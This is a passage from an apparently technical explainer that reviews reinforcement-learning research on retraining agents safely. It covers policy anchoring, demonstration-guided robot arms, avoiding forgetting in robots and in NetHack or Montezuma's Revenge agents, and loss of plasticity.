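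They suggest running SPACE several times, using each result as the next anchor. An experiment on a traffic task gives this idea some support. They trained a policy without an anchor and then used it as the old policy for SPACE, which earned more reward and met the limit sooner.

### Apples, traffic lights and a human driver

Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on five simulated tasks:

| Task | What earns reward | What the limit restricts |
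|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collecting green apples | Collecting red apples |
| Circle | Moving fast around a wide circle | Leaving a strip narrower than the circle |
| Grid | Fast traffic through a grid of junctions | Lights that stay red for over 7 seconds |
| Bottleneck | Cars getting through a merge | Human-driven cars that crawl for over 10 seconds |
| Car racing | Covering the track | Braking more than 5 times |

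For the racing task, the old policy came from 20 minutes of play by a person who was trying to stay in lane and didn't know about the braking limit. This policy drove poorly and earned a reward of only about 5. SPACE moved closer to the old policy early in training and further away later, and reached a reward above 40.

The researchers compared SPACE with four methods that add an anchor to the reward, two with a fixed weight and two with a weight that is meant to fade. They also tested a constrained algorithm that doesn't use the old policy. They report that SPACE earned 40% more reward on average, with a tenth of the violations. It was the only method that met the limits in the traffic and racing tasks. In the grid task, it earned less reward than some other methods, but those methods broke the limit.

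The fixed anchors did not improve the reward and led the agent to break the limit more often. We would expect this from the warehouse example, because a fixed anchor keeps pulling the agent towards the old policy after it has stopped being useful.

The case against fading anchors is weaker. They improved slowly in the traffic and racing tasks, but in the gather and circle tasks they did about as well as SPACE or slightly better, according to the paper's appendix. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the paper's formula sets each fading weight to the previous weight raised to a power between 0 and 1. A weight that starts at 1 would never fade under this formula, so the experiments presumably used a different schedule.

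The researchers also ran SPACE with h_D held fixed to test whether the growing region mattered. In the circle task with a four-legged robot, the version with a growing region earned 2.3 times as much reward. In the simplest gather task, the growing region made no difference, and the agent moved closer to the old policy throughout training. A growing region seems to matter when the old policy is a poor guide to the new task, and an engineer may not know beforehand whether it is.

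An old policy can be useful even if it breaks the new limit. In the grid task, anchoring the agent to an illegal policy helped it reach legal behaviour faster. In the gather and circle tasks, an old policy that earned more reward but broke the limit sped up early learning, while a cautious one with almost no cost led to faster gains later.

The appendix also reports tests of ordinary fine-tuning. The agent first imitated the old policy until it earned the same reward, then trained on the new task's reward. In the simplest gather task, the fine-tuned agent never exceeded the old policy's reward, while SPACE did. In three other gather and circle tasks, it met the cost limit but seldom improved its reward. In the racing task, it eventually matched SPACE, but more slowly and with more violations.

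Yang and colleagues blame low entropy. After imitating the old policy, the agent rarely tried other actions. This fits the calculation for the warehouse robot, in which a rare action takes a long time to become common. But they didn't repeat the test at higher entropy, so the poor quality of the old policies may explain part of the result.

An agent trained with SPACE still breaks safety limits while it is learning to meet them, though less often than agents trained with the alternatives.

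### Poor demonstrations for a robot arm

The racing agent started from scratch, with a person's driving as a guide. Engineers can also keep the old weights and add demonstrations of what to do under the new conditions. Sun, Van and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning* with a robot arm that reaches for a cube without hitting a box.

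Cameras keep a simulated copy of the arm and its workspace up to date. The simulated arm attempts each task first, and the real arm moves only if the attempt succeeds. When the researchers replaced a small obstacle with a larger one, the simulated arm hit it under the old policy, which triggered retraining. The original training took about a million steps, and the retraining took another 150,000.

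Safety was part of the reward here rather than a separate limit. The arm lost as many points for each step within 10 centimetres of the obstacle as it gained by moving 2 centimetres closer to the cube.

All the agents used SAC, the algorithm from the lander experiment, and started from the same old weights and replay buffer. One method added an imitation term to the actor's training that penalised actions for differing from the demonstrated ones. Another used the same term but switched it off wherever the critic rated the agent's own action at least as highly as the demonstrated one.

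With poor demonstrations, these two methods ended with training success rates of 7.3% and 3.5%. The demonstrations consisted of one 50-step attempt, repeated ten times, by a trained policy that chose its actions at random according to its probabilities. With ten good demonstrations from an expert policy, every method succeeded more than 90% of the time, so the failure depended on the demonstrations.

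Plain SAC, retrained without demonstrations, reached 93.8%. In this scene, the old weights and further practice were enough, and even good demonstrations didn't reliably speed up retraining.

Sun and colleagues propose a method to make bad demonstrations less harmful. A second actor imitates the demonstrations, while the main actor learns only from reward. The critic estimates the value of each actor's action in the next state, then learns from a weighted average that gives the higher estimate 80% of the weight. If the estimates are 10 for the main actor and 6 for the imitator, the average is 9.2. The demonstrations can therefore influence the critic's estimates, but the main actor incurs no penalty for ignoring them. With the same poor demonstrations, the two versions of this method reached 80.5% and 85.0%.

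The result was similar when a person guided the simulated arm with a virtual-reality controller but always stopped short of the cube. In tests after training, the two-actor method succeeded 83% to 100% of the time and the imitation methods 0% to 17%. In 10 of the 12 imitation runs, the automatic tuning raised SAC's temperature from about 0.04 to values between 43 and 444. At a temperature of 43, a policy choosing between two options picks the one worth 2 points more only 51% of the time, so its choices are almost random.

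These results don't prove that the imitation term caused the failures. The methods that used it also filled half of each training batch with demonstrations, while the two-actor method trained its critic and main actor only on the agent's own experience. Sun and colleagues point out that their comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

The order reversed in another scene, where the researchers replaced the obstacle with a tall box and supplied demonstrations from a scripted route. The imitation method succeeded in 100% of tests, while the two-actor method and plain SAC each succeeded in 17%. The imitation method still reached 100% when the demonstrations stopped 29 centimetres short of the cube. Plain SAC rarely solved this scene, so pulling the agent directly towards a workable route probably helped more than leaving it free to ignore that route. An anchor can thus help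 a great deal when the agent would otherwise fail, but engineers need a way to tell whether the example is good.

### Forgetting a limit that hasn't changed

In the SPACE and robot-arm experiments, the agents had to learn to meet a new limit or avoid a new obstacle. Even when the safety rule stays the same, retraining can make an agent lose the behaviour that kept it within the limit.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested this with three simulated robots. Two must run as far as they can without exceeding a speed limit. One is a two-legged "cheetah" that loses its front or back leg and later gets it back, and the other is a four-legged "ant" that loses two legs at a time. The third is an arm that closes a faucet, presses a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three tasks. A coffee mug stands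 in its way, and safety is measured by how many degrees the mug tips. The changes are abrupt, the algorithm is given their timing, and the safety limits apply only on average.

The researchers propose two algorithms, both based on elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard way to reduce forgetting. After each task, EWC estimates how important each weight θᵢ was to the policy. It then adds a penalty for changing the important ones:

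Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the weight's value at the end of the old task, λ sets the overall strength, and Fᵢ is the weight's importance. Fᵢ is large if a small change to the weight would noticeably alter the probabilities of the actions the agent took.

Safe EWC keeps this penalty and also subtracts 5 times the cost from the reward. The other algorithm, Cost-Fisher EWC, leaves the reward unchanged and instead divides each step's contribution to the importance estimate Fᵢ by the step's cost plus 1. A step with a cost of 9 counts a tenth as much as a safe one, so the weights behind unsafe actions can change more easily.

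The table compares them with PPO (the standard algorithm that both build on), PPO with ordinary EWC, and two constrained algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lag. CPO comes from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, and PPO-Lag adjusts a penalty on cost, as in the warehouse example. Forgetting is the drop in score when a task returns, divided by the agent's earlier gain on that task.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
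|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,000 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,000 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 69,000 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 0.03 | 56,000 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,000 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.51 | 126,000 |

On the cheetah, Safe EWC had the lowest cost and the least forgetting of the methods in the table, and it earned more reward than either constrained algorithm. On the ant, it also had the lowest cost, 312 against 886 for CPO, with about the same reward. On the arm, it hardly learned the tasks. It succeeded only 14% of the time, so its low forgetting there means little because it had few skills to lose. The arm's costs also varied between runs and tasks, with standard deviations often larger than the averages, so small differences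 between them are not meaningful.

Cost-Fisher EWC did not make the agents safe. It gives less protection to the weights behind unsafe actions, but nothing in its reward discourages those actions, so the agent can learn them again.

It is less clear how much EWC contributed to Safe EWC's success. Ordinary EWC barely reduced the cheetah's cost, while adding the penalty on cost reduced it from 6,423 to 393. None of the methods combines plain PPO with the same fixed penalty, so EWC's contribution can't be isolated. PPO-Lag, which had a cost of 831, is the closest to that combination, but its penalty changes during training.

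The researchers also tried moving the cost penalty from the reward to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The results matched those of PPO with ordinary EWC in every reported digit. The researchers suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms. A simpler explanation may be that the code adds recorded costs to the loss. Those costs are constants, so adding them would not affect the direction in which training moves the weights. A penalty in the reward does affect it, because it makes costly actions look worse than the alternatives.

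The forgetting scores in the table cover only reward or task success. To see whether agents also forget safety, Coursey and colleagues looked at the cost around each change of task. When CPO switched from the faucet to the button, the mug suddenly tipped much more, though the rule about it hadn't changed. The cost jumped again when the button task came up a second time.

Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes. The second jump is good evidence for this, because the agent had already trained on the button task with the mug in the way. The first jump may not be forgetting, because an arm that has learned to avoid a mug on its way to a faucet may never have learned to avoid one on its way to a button.

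Safe EWC showed no such jump, but it also rarely completed the tasks, and an arm that rarely reaches for objects has few chances to tip a mug. So the experiment doesn't yet show that an agent can stay safe and still complete its tasks when the task changes. Protecting the weights behind rewarded behaviour can help preserve ordinary skills, but it does not seem to be enough to preserve a safety limit.

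### Handing over from a safe guide

Engineers can keep a separate safe policy that the new agent depends on less over time, rather than relying on one network to retain the limit. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, call their version SaGui, short for safe guide. The guide meets the limit but has learned nothing about the task, which makes it roughly the opposite of the old policy in SPACE, which may be able to do the task but break the limit.

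The guide trains in a simulator or laboratory, where accidents are acceptable. It has a cost limit but no task reward, and it earns points simply for moving around, so that it learns to cover a lot of ground safely. A second network, the student, then learns the real task. At each step the student receives

r + β log π_guide(a|s)

where r is the task reward and π_guide(a|s) is the probability that the guide would have taken the same action. The weight β is the price of cost, which falls once the student is within the limit. If the guide gives an action a probability of 1%, the student loses 9.2 points for it at a price of 2 but only 0.46 at a price of 0.1. The anchor thus fades as the student becomes safe, with no fixed timetable.

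A student that is still learning can cause accidents however strongly the reward favours the guide, so the guide also helps collect data. The researchers tried two arrangements. In one, the guide's share of the actions shrinks steadily during training. In the other, which they call control-switch, the student starts every episode, and the guide takes over for the rest of it after the first unsafe event.

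In tests on three navigation tasks with hazards to avoid, control-switch kept the average cost within the limit throughout training. The steady fade-out exceeded the limit on the two harder tasks, presumably because it reduces the guide's role whether or not the student is ready. When the guide collected all the data, training was safe but the student didn't learn a good, safe policy of its own. The student broke the limit early in training when it collected all the data itself.

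The researchers also tested the more obvious approach of training a safe policy further on the task. The agents did not stay safe, and sometimes did worse than agents trained from scratch. One agent that also started with its old value estimates clearly struggled to adapt to the new reward. These results agree with the jumps in CPO's cost when its task changed, and suggest that safe starting weights offer little protection once training begins to change them.

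SaGui requires the same things to be dangerous in the simulator and the real task, and the guide's cost limit to be at least as strict as the real one. If engineers redefine a near miss to include forklifts, a guide that has only learned to avoid people may not help. With control-switch, the guide takes over only after an unsafe event. This is acceptable when the limit allows a few such events per episode, but not when the first one could injure someone.

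*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that hands control to a cautious old policy before the agent reaches the cost limit. SOOPER learns a model of how the surroundings respond to actions. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost still to come if the agent takes that action and then follows the old policy. If the total would reach the limit, the old policy acts instead. With a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the agent may take an action with a predicted cost of 3 but not one with a predicted cost of 5.

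The prediction is pessimistic because it includes a penalty for uncertainty. As the model improves, this penalty shrinks and the old policy takes over less often. The new policy trains inside the model. Whenever the old policy would have taken over, the episode ends and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the old policy would have earned from there. This encourages the agent to find safe routes that earn more than the old policy.

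Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. By the end of training, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as the old policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. They also proved that SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the limit with high probability during training. The proof assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable and that the old policy is safe in the new conditions. An old policy that breaks the new limit, like some of those in the SPACE experiments, would not work as a fallback.

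## Game agents that forget skills before they need them

The robots that Coursey and colleagues trained lost skills from an earlier task, and the loss showed when that task came back. An agent can also lose a skill that it needs for the task it is retraining on. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) found this in two video games and a simulated robot arm, and called it forgetting of pretrained capabilities.

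Suppose a robot arm can already pick up an object and put it somewhere else. In the new task, the object sits in a closed drawer, so the arm has to open the drawer first. Early in retraining, every attempt ends at the closed drawer. The arm gets no practice with objects, while training on the drawer keeps changing the weights it uses to handle them. In the researchers' simulation, the arm forgot how to handle objects before it had learned to open the drawer, and then struggled to relearn the skill.

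The researchers divide the states of a task into two sets. Near states are easy to reach from the start, and the agent visits them often. The agent can reach far states only through near ones, so it rarely visits far states until it has made some progress. In the drawer task, the near states are those with the drawer closed.

Forgetting is usually a concern because an agent may need to return to its old task, but here the engineers only want it to do well on the new one. In supervised learning, they could mostly ignore forgetting in that case because the training data covers the whole new task from the start. A reinforcement-learning agent's data, however, covers only the states it can currently reach.

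Wołczyk and colleagues describe two versions of the problem:

- In a state coverage gap, the agent is good in the far states but never learned the near ones. The arm in front of the drawer is an example.
- In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that can do the whole task. It is decent everywhere, but its small errors add up, so it seldom gets far. While training corrects its behaviour in the near states, its behaviour in the far ones gets worse.

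### How practice on near states damages far ones

The researchers built a toy task that is simple enough to work through by hand. An agent starts at home, walks right to fetch an apple, then walks left to bring it back. It gets 1 point for each step in the correct direction and loses 1 for each step in the wrong one. Its only input is a number o, which is −c on the way out and c on the way home. It moves right with probability

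p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·o + b)))

where w and b are its only two weights. The agent has already learned to walk home, and has never had to fetch the apple.

Suppose c is 0.1 and the agent starts with weights of zero and learns to walk home. Each gradient step changes b ten times as much as w. By the time the agent moves left 98% of the time on the way home, w is about −0.4 and b is about −4. Since b has the same effect in both phases, the agent also moves left 98% of the time on the way out, which is wrong.

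Retraining corrects this mainly by raising b. If the apple is 30 steps away and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, the agent must move right about 65% of the time to reach it in an average episode. By the time training on the way out alone has taught the agent to do this, it moves left only 39% of the time on the way home, so it has lost the old skill when it starts to need it.

The result depends on how the old skill is stored. With c = 2, learning to walk home changes w more than b, and by the same calculation the agent moves right 92% of the time on the way out before any retraining. Wołczyk and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained agents on this task. Forgetting was worse with small values of c. It was also worse when the apple was further away, because the agent took longer to reach the second phase.

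Nobody can trace the weights of a large network this way. But the example shows that forgetting can happen even in a simple network with an unchanged reward. It requires only shared weights and a delay before the agent can practise the old skill again.

### Four ways to keep the old skill

The researchers compared plain retraining with four remedies. Three of them add a term, weighted by a constant, to the actor's training. In the formulas, π* is the old policy and π is the new one.

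**Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** penalizes changes to important weights, using the same penalty as Coursey and colleagues. The penalty applies directly to the weights, whatever state the agent is in.

**Imitation on stored states**, or behavioural cloning, needs a collection B of states from the earlier training. Throughout retraining, the new policy has to keep giving similar action probabilities in those states:

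L = E[ KL(π*(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)) ], for states s drawn from B

**Kickstarting** uses the same divergence but measures it in the states that the agent is visiting now:

L = E[ KL(π*(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)) ], for states s that π visits

**Old data in the replay buffer**, which the researchers call episodic memory, adds no new term. They put 10,000 steps from the old tasks into a buffer of 100,000 and never overwrite them. Once the buffer is full, with ℓ for the algorithm's ordinary loss, training minimises roughly

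L = 0.9 E[ℓ on new steps] + 0.1 E[ℓ on old steps]

This works only with algorithms that learn from a replay buffer, so the researchers could use it for the robot arm but not for the two games.

Both divergence formulas put the old policy first, the reverse of the order in SPACE. For the warehouse robot that moves from a 99/1 split between routes to an even one, the divergence is therefore 0.9 bits instead of 2.3. With this order, the agent is penalised fairly lightly for trying new actions but heavily for giving up an action that the old policy nearly always took.

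None of the three added terms applies to the critic's weights. Wołczyk and colleagues chose this because of earlier results, such as those on transfer between robot-arm tasks, where constraining the critic made learning worse.

### A robot arm with four jobs in a row

In the main robot experiment, a simulated arm had to do four jobs in one episode: hammer in a nail, push an object to a given place, pull a peg out of a wall and push another object around a wall. Each job began only when the one before was done. The researchers first trained an agent with SAC on the last two jobs until it always succeeded. They then retrained it on the full sequence, so the first two jobs were the near states.

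With imitation on stored states, the arm completed all four jobs in 80% of episodes. If the jobs were equally hard and independent, that would require a success rate of about 95% on each. Keeping old data in the replay buffer came second and EWC third. Plain retraining was hardly better than training from scratch, even though the agent already knew half of the sequence at the start.

After 100,000 steps of plain retraining, the agent had forgotten how to do the last job. Its success rate was already zero, even though the policy still gave high probability to some of the right actions, because a few wrong actions are enough to spoil a long movement. When the arm later relearned the job, it gave the old actions a lower probability than before. The researchers conclude that it had found a different solution instead of recovering the first one.

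They also varied how many unfamiliar jobs came before the familiar ones. The table shows how much the old training helped with the last job. It uses the scale from the earlier transfer tests, where 0 means no gain over training from scratch and 1 is the maximum.

| New jobs before the old ones | Plain retraining | EWC | Imitation on stored states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
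| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The figures for plain retraining are uncertain, and even with one new job the true value could be zero. Imitation kept almost all of the benefit, however long the arm went before using the old skill.

The most convincing test reversed the order, putting the familiar jobs first. The arm practised them from the start, and the researchers saw no forgetting. Plain retraining then did as well as the remedies or slightly better. Since the agent and the four jobs were the same, the delay before the arm reaches the familiar jobs seems to cause the forgetting.

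Forgetting also occurred when the arm had no new skill to learn. In one test, the near jobs were copies of the far ones, except that the researchers added a constant to all of the arm's readings. Adding 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some and 1 wiped out the old skill.

The main experiment used 10,000 stored samples to protect a skill, but 100 were enough to keep performance good. With 100, the old skills dipped further at the beginning. Making the network wider or deeper had no clear effect on forgetting, but all the networks were small, with at most four layers of 1,024 units.

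### The later rooms of Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 video game in which the player crosses a temple full of traps, collecting keys and treasure. Rewards are rare, so it is a standard test of exploration. Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent only on the game from the seventh room onwards, then retrained it on the whole game. The agent learned with PPO and received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

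At regular intervals, the researchers placed the agent directly in the seventh room to test whether it could still get through. Under plain retraining, its success rate fell considerably while it learned the earlier rooms. After about 20 million steps, the agent began to reach the seventh room by itself, and its success rate rose again, but not to the original level. With imitation or EWC, the rate stayed close to its original level.

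The agent with imitation also scored higher in the full game than the others, and it pulled ahead of plain retraining at around the same 20 million steps. This timing supports the explanation, since a preserved skill can't raise the score until the agent reaches the rooms that need it. The agent with EWC learned faster than plain retraining but levelled off at a lower score. It stayed competent in the seventh room, so the penalty may have restricted its weights too much for it to learn the rest of the game.

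Agents kept some of their old skills even without protection against forgetting. Those whose earlier training had started in the seventh room left the first room quickly, although they had never seen it, while an agent trained from scratch spent a long time there. Later in training, the agent with imitation visited a wider variety of rooms than the one retrained without it, so retraining without imitation may also weaken a general ability to explore.

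### Doubling the score in NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon exploration game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played, so an agent can't memorise a route and has to learn general habits. The player has to fight monsters, find food and descend through dozens of levels, and death is permanent.

The old policy in this experiment was a 33-million-weight network that another team had trained to copy AutoAscend, a bot with hand-written rules. The network learned from 115 billion recorded steps and scored an average of 5,218 points playing a human monk. AutoAscend regularly goes deeper into the dungeon, but the network rarely left the first level. Wołczyk and colleagues treat this as a case of imperfect cloning, where the near states are those on the first level.

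They retrained the network with a version of PPO and then played 1,000 games with the final policy from each run:

| Method | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain retraining | 647 | 1.02 |
| EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Imitation on stored states | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

After plain retraining, the agent lost seven-eighths of its original score and did worse than an agent trained from scratch. With EWC it lost less but still finished below its original score. Only imitation and kickstarting improved on the old policy. These results are averages, and individual games varied widely. With kickstarting, some games reached 50,000 points and many ended near 1,000.

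Forgotten skills on deeper levels probably don't explain the whole collapse. The old policy seldom left the first level, so it must have earned many of its points there. After plain retraining, the agent also stayed on that level but scored far less. It seems to have lost skills in the states it was visiting, perhaps ones that matter only late in a long game. The researchers also turned off the entropy reward in the runs with a remedy, which weakens the comparison. Plain retraining presumably kept that reward, so the extra randomness may have contributed to the damage.

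To test the agents directly on the far states, the researchers had AutoAscend play until it entered a given level, saved the game, and let each agent continue from there. They saved 200 games for the fourth level and 200 for Sokoban, a side branch where the player must push boulders into pits. On the fourth level, imitation and kickstarting both improved the agent's play consistently, while EWC helped only for a time.

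Imitation preserved the agent's skill at Sokoban, while kickstarting struggled to. Imitation used stored states from AutoAscend's games, which include the puzzle, so the agent rehearsed it throughout retraining. With kickstarting, the agent rehearses only the situations it meets, and early in retraining it never got as far as Sokoban. Kickstarting still had the higher overall score because the agents hardly ever reached the puzzle in ordinary games.

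### NetHack since 2024

In 2024, an agent playing a human monk scored 10,588, about twice the previous best for a neural network. It was still far from winning, as the dungeon has more than 50 levels and the agent's average was below the third.

Researchers have since become more critical of the score. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (2026) notes that an agent can collect points indefinitely by killing weak monsters on the easy levels, and proposes rewarding it for seeing new parts of the map instead. This weakens the 2024 result only a little, since the agent with kickstarting also went deepest. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) adopted the new measure in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* and trained agents from scratch for 40 billion steps. Their agent found the entrance to Sokoban about twice as often as the next best method, partly because it had learned that going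 back up can be worthwhile. Its results can't be converted into points on the old scale.

Starting from imitation has also worked for language models. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave two small models a library of ready-made skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. They trained the models first to imitate a larger model's games, then with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised one model's score from 542 to 831 and the other's from 626 to 1,016. Without imitation first, they reached only 550 and 675. Neither model collapsed the way the plainly retrained network had in 2024. However, the reinforcement learning lasted only 264 updates, which left little time for forgetting. The models' size, over a hundred times that of the earlier network, may also have helped.

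On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt, playing a dwarvish Valkyrie through software it had written for itself. This was probably the first win by a language-model agent, according to Kenny's *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026). Hand-written bots had won before, as Ryan, Khan and Wilson note in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (2026). The search system built by Ryan, Khan and Wilson's company finds a winning sequence of moves within five minutes for nearly 80% of the dungeons it tries. Neither GPT-6 Astra's win nor the search system's result came from retraining a game-playing network, so the 2024 experiment is still useful for comparing remedies, but it no longer shows how well machines can play NetHack.

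### Where the anchor applies

Kickstarting performed best in NetHack but failed completely on the robot arm and Montezuma's Revenge, so Wołczyk and colleagues omitted its scores for both. The two divergence formulas differ only in which states they average over, and that difference is enough to explain the reversal.

The old policy's action probabilities in front of the closed drawer are meaningless, because the agent never learned what to do there. If the old policy gives pulling the handle a probability of 1% and some useless movement 99%, an agent that learns to pull the handle 99% of the time has a divergence of 6.5 bits from the old policy at every such step. Kickstarting penalises this divergence, and so penalises the agent for learning to pull the handle. Imitation on stored states doesn't, because those states contain no closed drawers.

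A weaker penalty wouldn't solve this, because a penalty weak enough to let the agent open the drawer would also give less protection to its skill at handling objects. Early in retraining, kickstarting doesn't directly protect that skill anyway, since the agent isn't visiting the states where it would use it.

In NetHack the old policy was a fair guide from the first move, so an anchor in the near states did little harm and probably some good, given how far plain retraining fell on the first level. As the agent got deeper into the dungeon, the anchor also applied in the states it reached there, including situations missing from the stored games. But the weight on kickstarting also shrank with every update, from 0.5 to about 0.07 after 100,000 updates, while the weight on imitation stayed at 2. Some of kickstarting's advantage may therefore come from leaving the agent freer to improve later.

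SPACE also measures distance from the old policy over the states the agent visits, so widening its allowed region lets the agent move further from that policy both where it is right and where it is wrong. An engineer who knows where the old policy is still right can instead keep the agent close to it in those states and leave the agent free in the others.

That knowledge is easy to get when the task has clear stages, like the robot arm's four jobs. NetHack has no such stages, and Wołczyk and colleagues suggest trying both methods when in doubt. The choice also depends on what the engineers have kept. Imitation needs states from the old training, while kickstarting needs only the old network. EWC needs no old states during retraining and adds the least computation, but it was the weakest of the remedies that worked in each environment.

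All of these methods can also preserve an old policy's mistakes, as when the imitation terms kept the box-avoiding arm close to bad demonstrations. Short-term reward is also an unreliable guide to which skills are worth keeping. Plain retraining made the NetHack agent forget Sokoban because solving the puzzle earns no immediate reward, though it unlocks equipment the player needs much later.

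## When a trained network learns worse than a fresh one

The remedies for forgetting keep an agent close to its old weights or its old behaviour. They rely on the old network being a good starting point for further learning, but sometimes it learns worse than a freshly initialised one. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) calls this plasticity loss. Discarding the weights of such a network would let the agent learn better, but it would also erase everything the agent can already do.

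Long training can reduce a network's ability to learn anything new. A network may also learn most tasks normally but fail on one because of the task it learned just before. This second problem, called negative transfer, can happen after a single change of task. Methods designed for the first problem don't reliably fix it.

### An ant that lost its walk and couldn't relearn it

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot, known as the ant, to move forwards as fast as it could. The agent controlled the torque at eight joints. It earned reward for the distance covered, plus 1 point for every time step, and lost reward for large actions and hard contact with the ground. It learned with PPO, an algorithm that trains on recent experience and then discards it.

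In one experiment, the friction between the ant's feet and the floor changed every 2 million steps. The researchers drew each new value from a range of 0.02, which is very slippery, to 2.00. Later changes were no harder on average than earlier ones, so an agent that could still learn should have kept recovering. On average over 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

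In another experiment, the friction stayed constant for 50 million steps. The reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. Researchers typically stop this kind of experiment at 3 million steps, so they would miss the collapse.

The network has to keep fitting changing data even when the task stays the same. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that an agent meets different states as its policy changes, and that its critic learns from targets that include the critic's own changing estimates.

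Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to both forgetting and lost plasticity. The ant had a good policy at 3 million steps and then forgot it. Its failure to relearn walking over tens of millions of further steps indicates lost plasticity, since the same network had learned to walk in under 3 million steps when it was new.

### Silent units and growing weights

The actor and the critic each had two hidden layers of 256 units. In the most common design, called ReLU, a unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If the sum is negative in every state the agent meets, small changes to the unit's incoming weights don't change the network's output, so their gradient is zero and training can't revive the unit. Researchers call such a unit dormant or dead. Most of the units in the ant's network became dormant.

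The units' outputs also became less varied. Dohare and colleagues found that the stable rank, roughly the number of independent patterns needed to account for 99% of a layer's activity, dropped markedly during training. If all 256 units rise and fall together, the stable rank is 1, and the layer carries no more information than a single unit. The average size of the weights also kept growing, and large weights often go with slower learning.

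Adam, the optimiser that PPO used, was part of the cause. It divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. By default, the newest gradient makes up 10% of the first average but only 0.1% of the second. If the gradient has been steady at 1 and then jumps to 100, the numerator rises to 10.9 but the denominator only to 3.3, so the step is 3.3 times the usual size. If the newest gradient makes up 1% of both averages, the same jump produces a step only a fifth of the usual size. This setting made the ant's decline less severe but did not prevent it.

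### Replacing the units that do least

The researchers' own remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of resetting to ordinary training:

1. After each update, estimate how much every unit contributes to the next layer.
2. In each layer, find the unit that contributes least, ignoring any that are less than 10,000 updates old.
3. Give this unit new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero.
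4. Do this rarely. In the ant's network, the algorithm replaced 0.01% of the eligible units per update, or about one unit per layer every 39 updates.

The estimate u in the first step is a running average:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w|

where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights w. A dormant unit has h = 0, so its estimate shrinks towards zero and it soon comes up for replacement. A new unit has no effect on the ant's behaviour at first, because its outgoing weights are zero. This also gives it an estimate of zero, and without the age limit the algorithm would replace it again immediately.

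Dohare and colleagues combined this method with mild L2 regularisation, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. The ant then largely recovered after each change of friction, and on the constant floor it kept improving for all 50 million steps. L2 regularisation alone also prevented the collapse, but the penalty had to be ten times as strong. The researchers say the stronger penalty made the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour.

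An engineer who retrains an agent only once may not need any of this. Dohare and colleagues also trained an image classifier on 100 classes, adding five at a time. Its earlier training helped it beat a network trained from scratch for the first 40 classes, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch. The researchers therefore don't expect continual backpropagation to add much to ordinary fine-tuning, where the data change only a few times.

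The method also does not protect old skills. It measures how much each unit contributes on current data, so the units behind a warehouse robot's docking skill could look useless after a month of short delivery trips.

### When one task spoils the next

*Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) found that a single change of task could cause failure in experiments with a simulated robot arm. One sequence of tasks was sweep-into, push-wall (pushing an object around a wall) and window-close. Agents trained from scratch with either SAC or PPO learned push-wall and window-close easily within 3 million steps.

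Agents that had first trained on sweep-into for 3 million steps failed completely at push-wall, with both algorithms. The same networks then trained on window-close and did much better. If they had lost their general ability to learn, they should have struggled with window-close as well.

The usual measures of plasticity gave mixed results. During push-wall, the networks had many dormant units and a low feature rank, as the ant's network did. But training was still changing their weights a good deal, and the loss still curved in many directions, both supposedly signs that a network can learn.

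Ahn and colleagues also tried four remedies, each aimed at one of these measures: resetting dormant units, preserving the rank of the features, changing the activation function, and keeping the weight distribution close to its initial form. With each, success at push-wall stayed well below that of an agent trained from scratch. The published version of the paper, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds that methods designed to increase positive transfer didn't solve the problem either.

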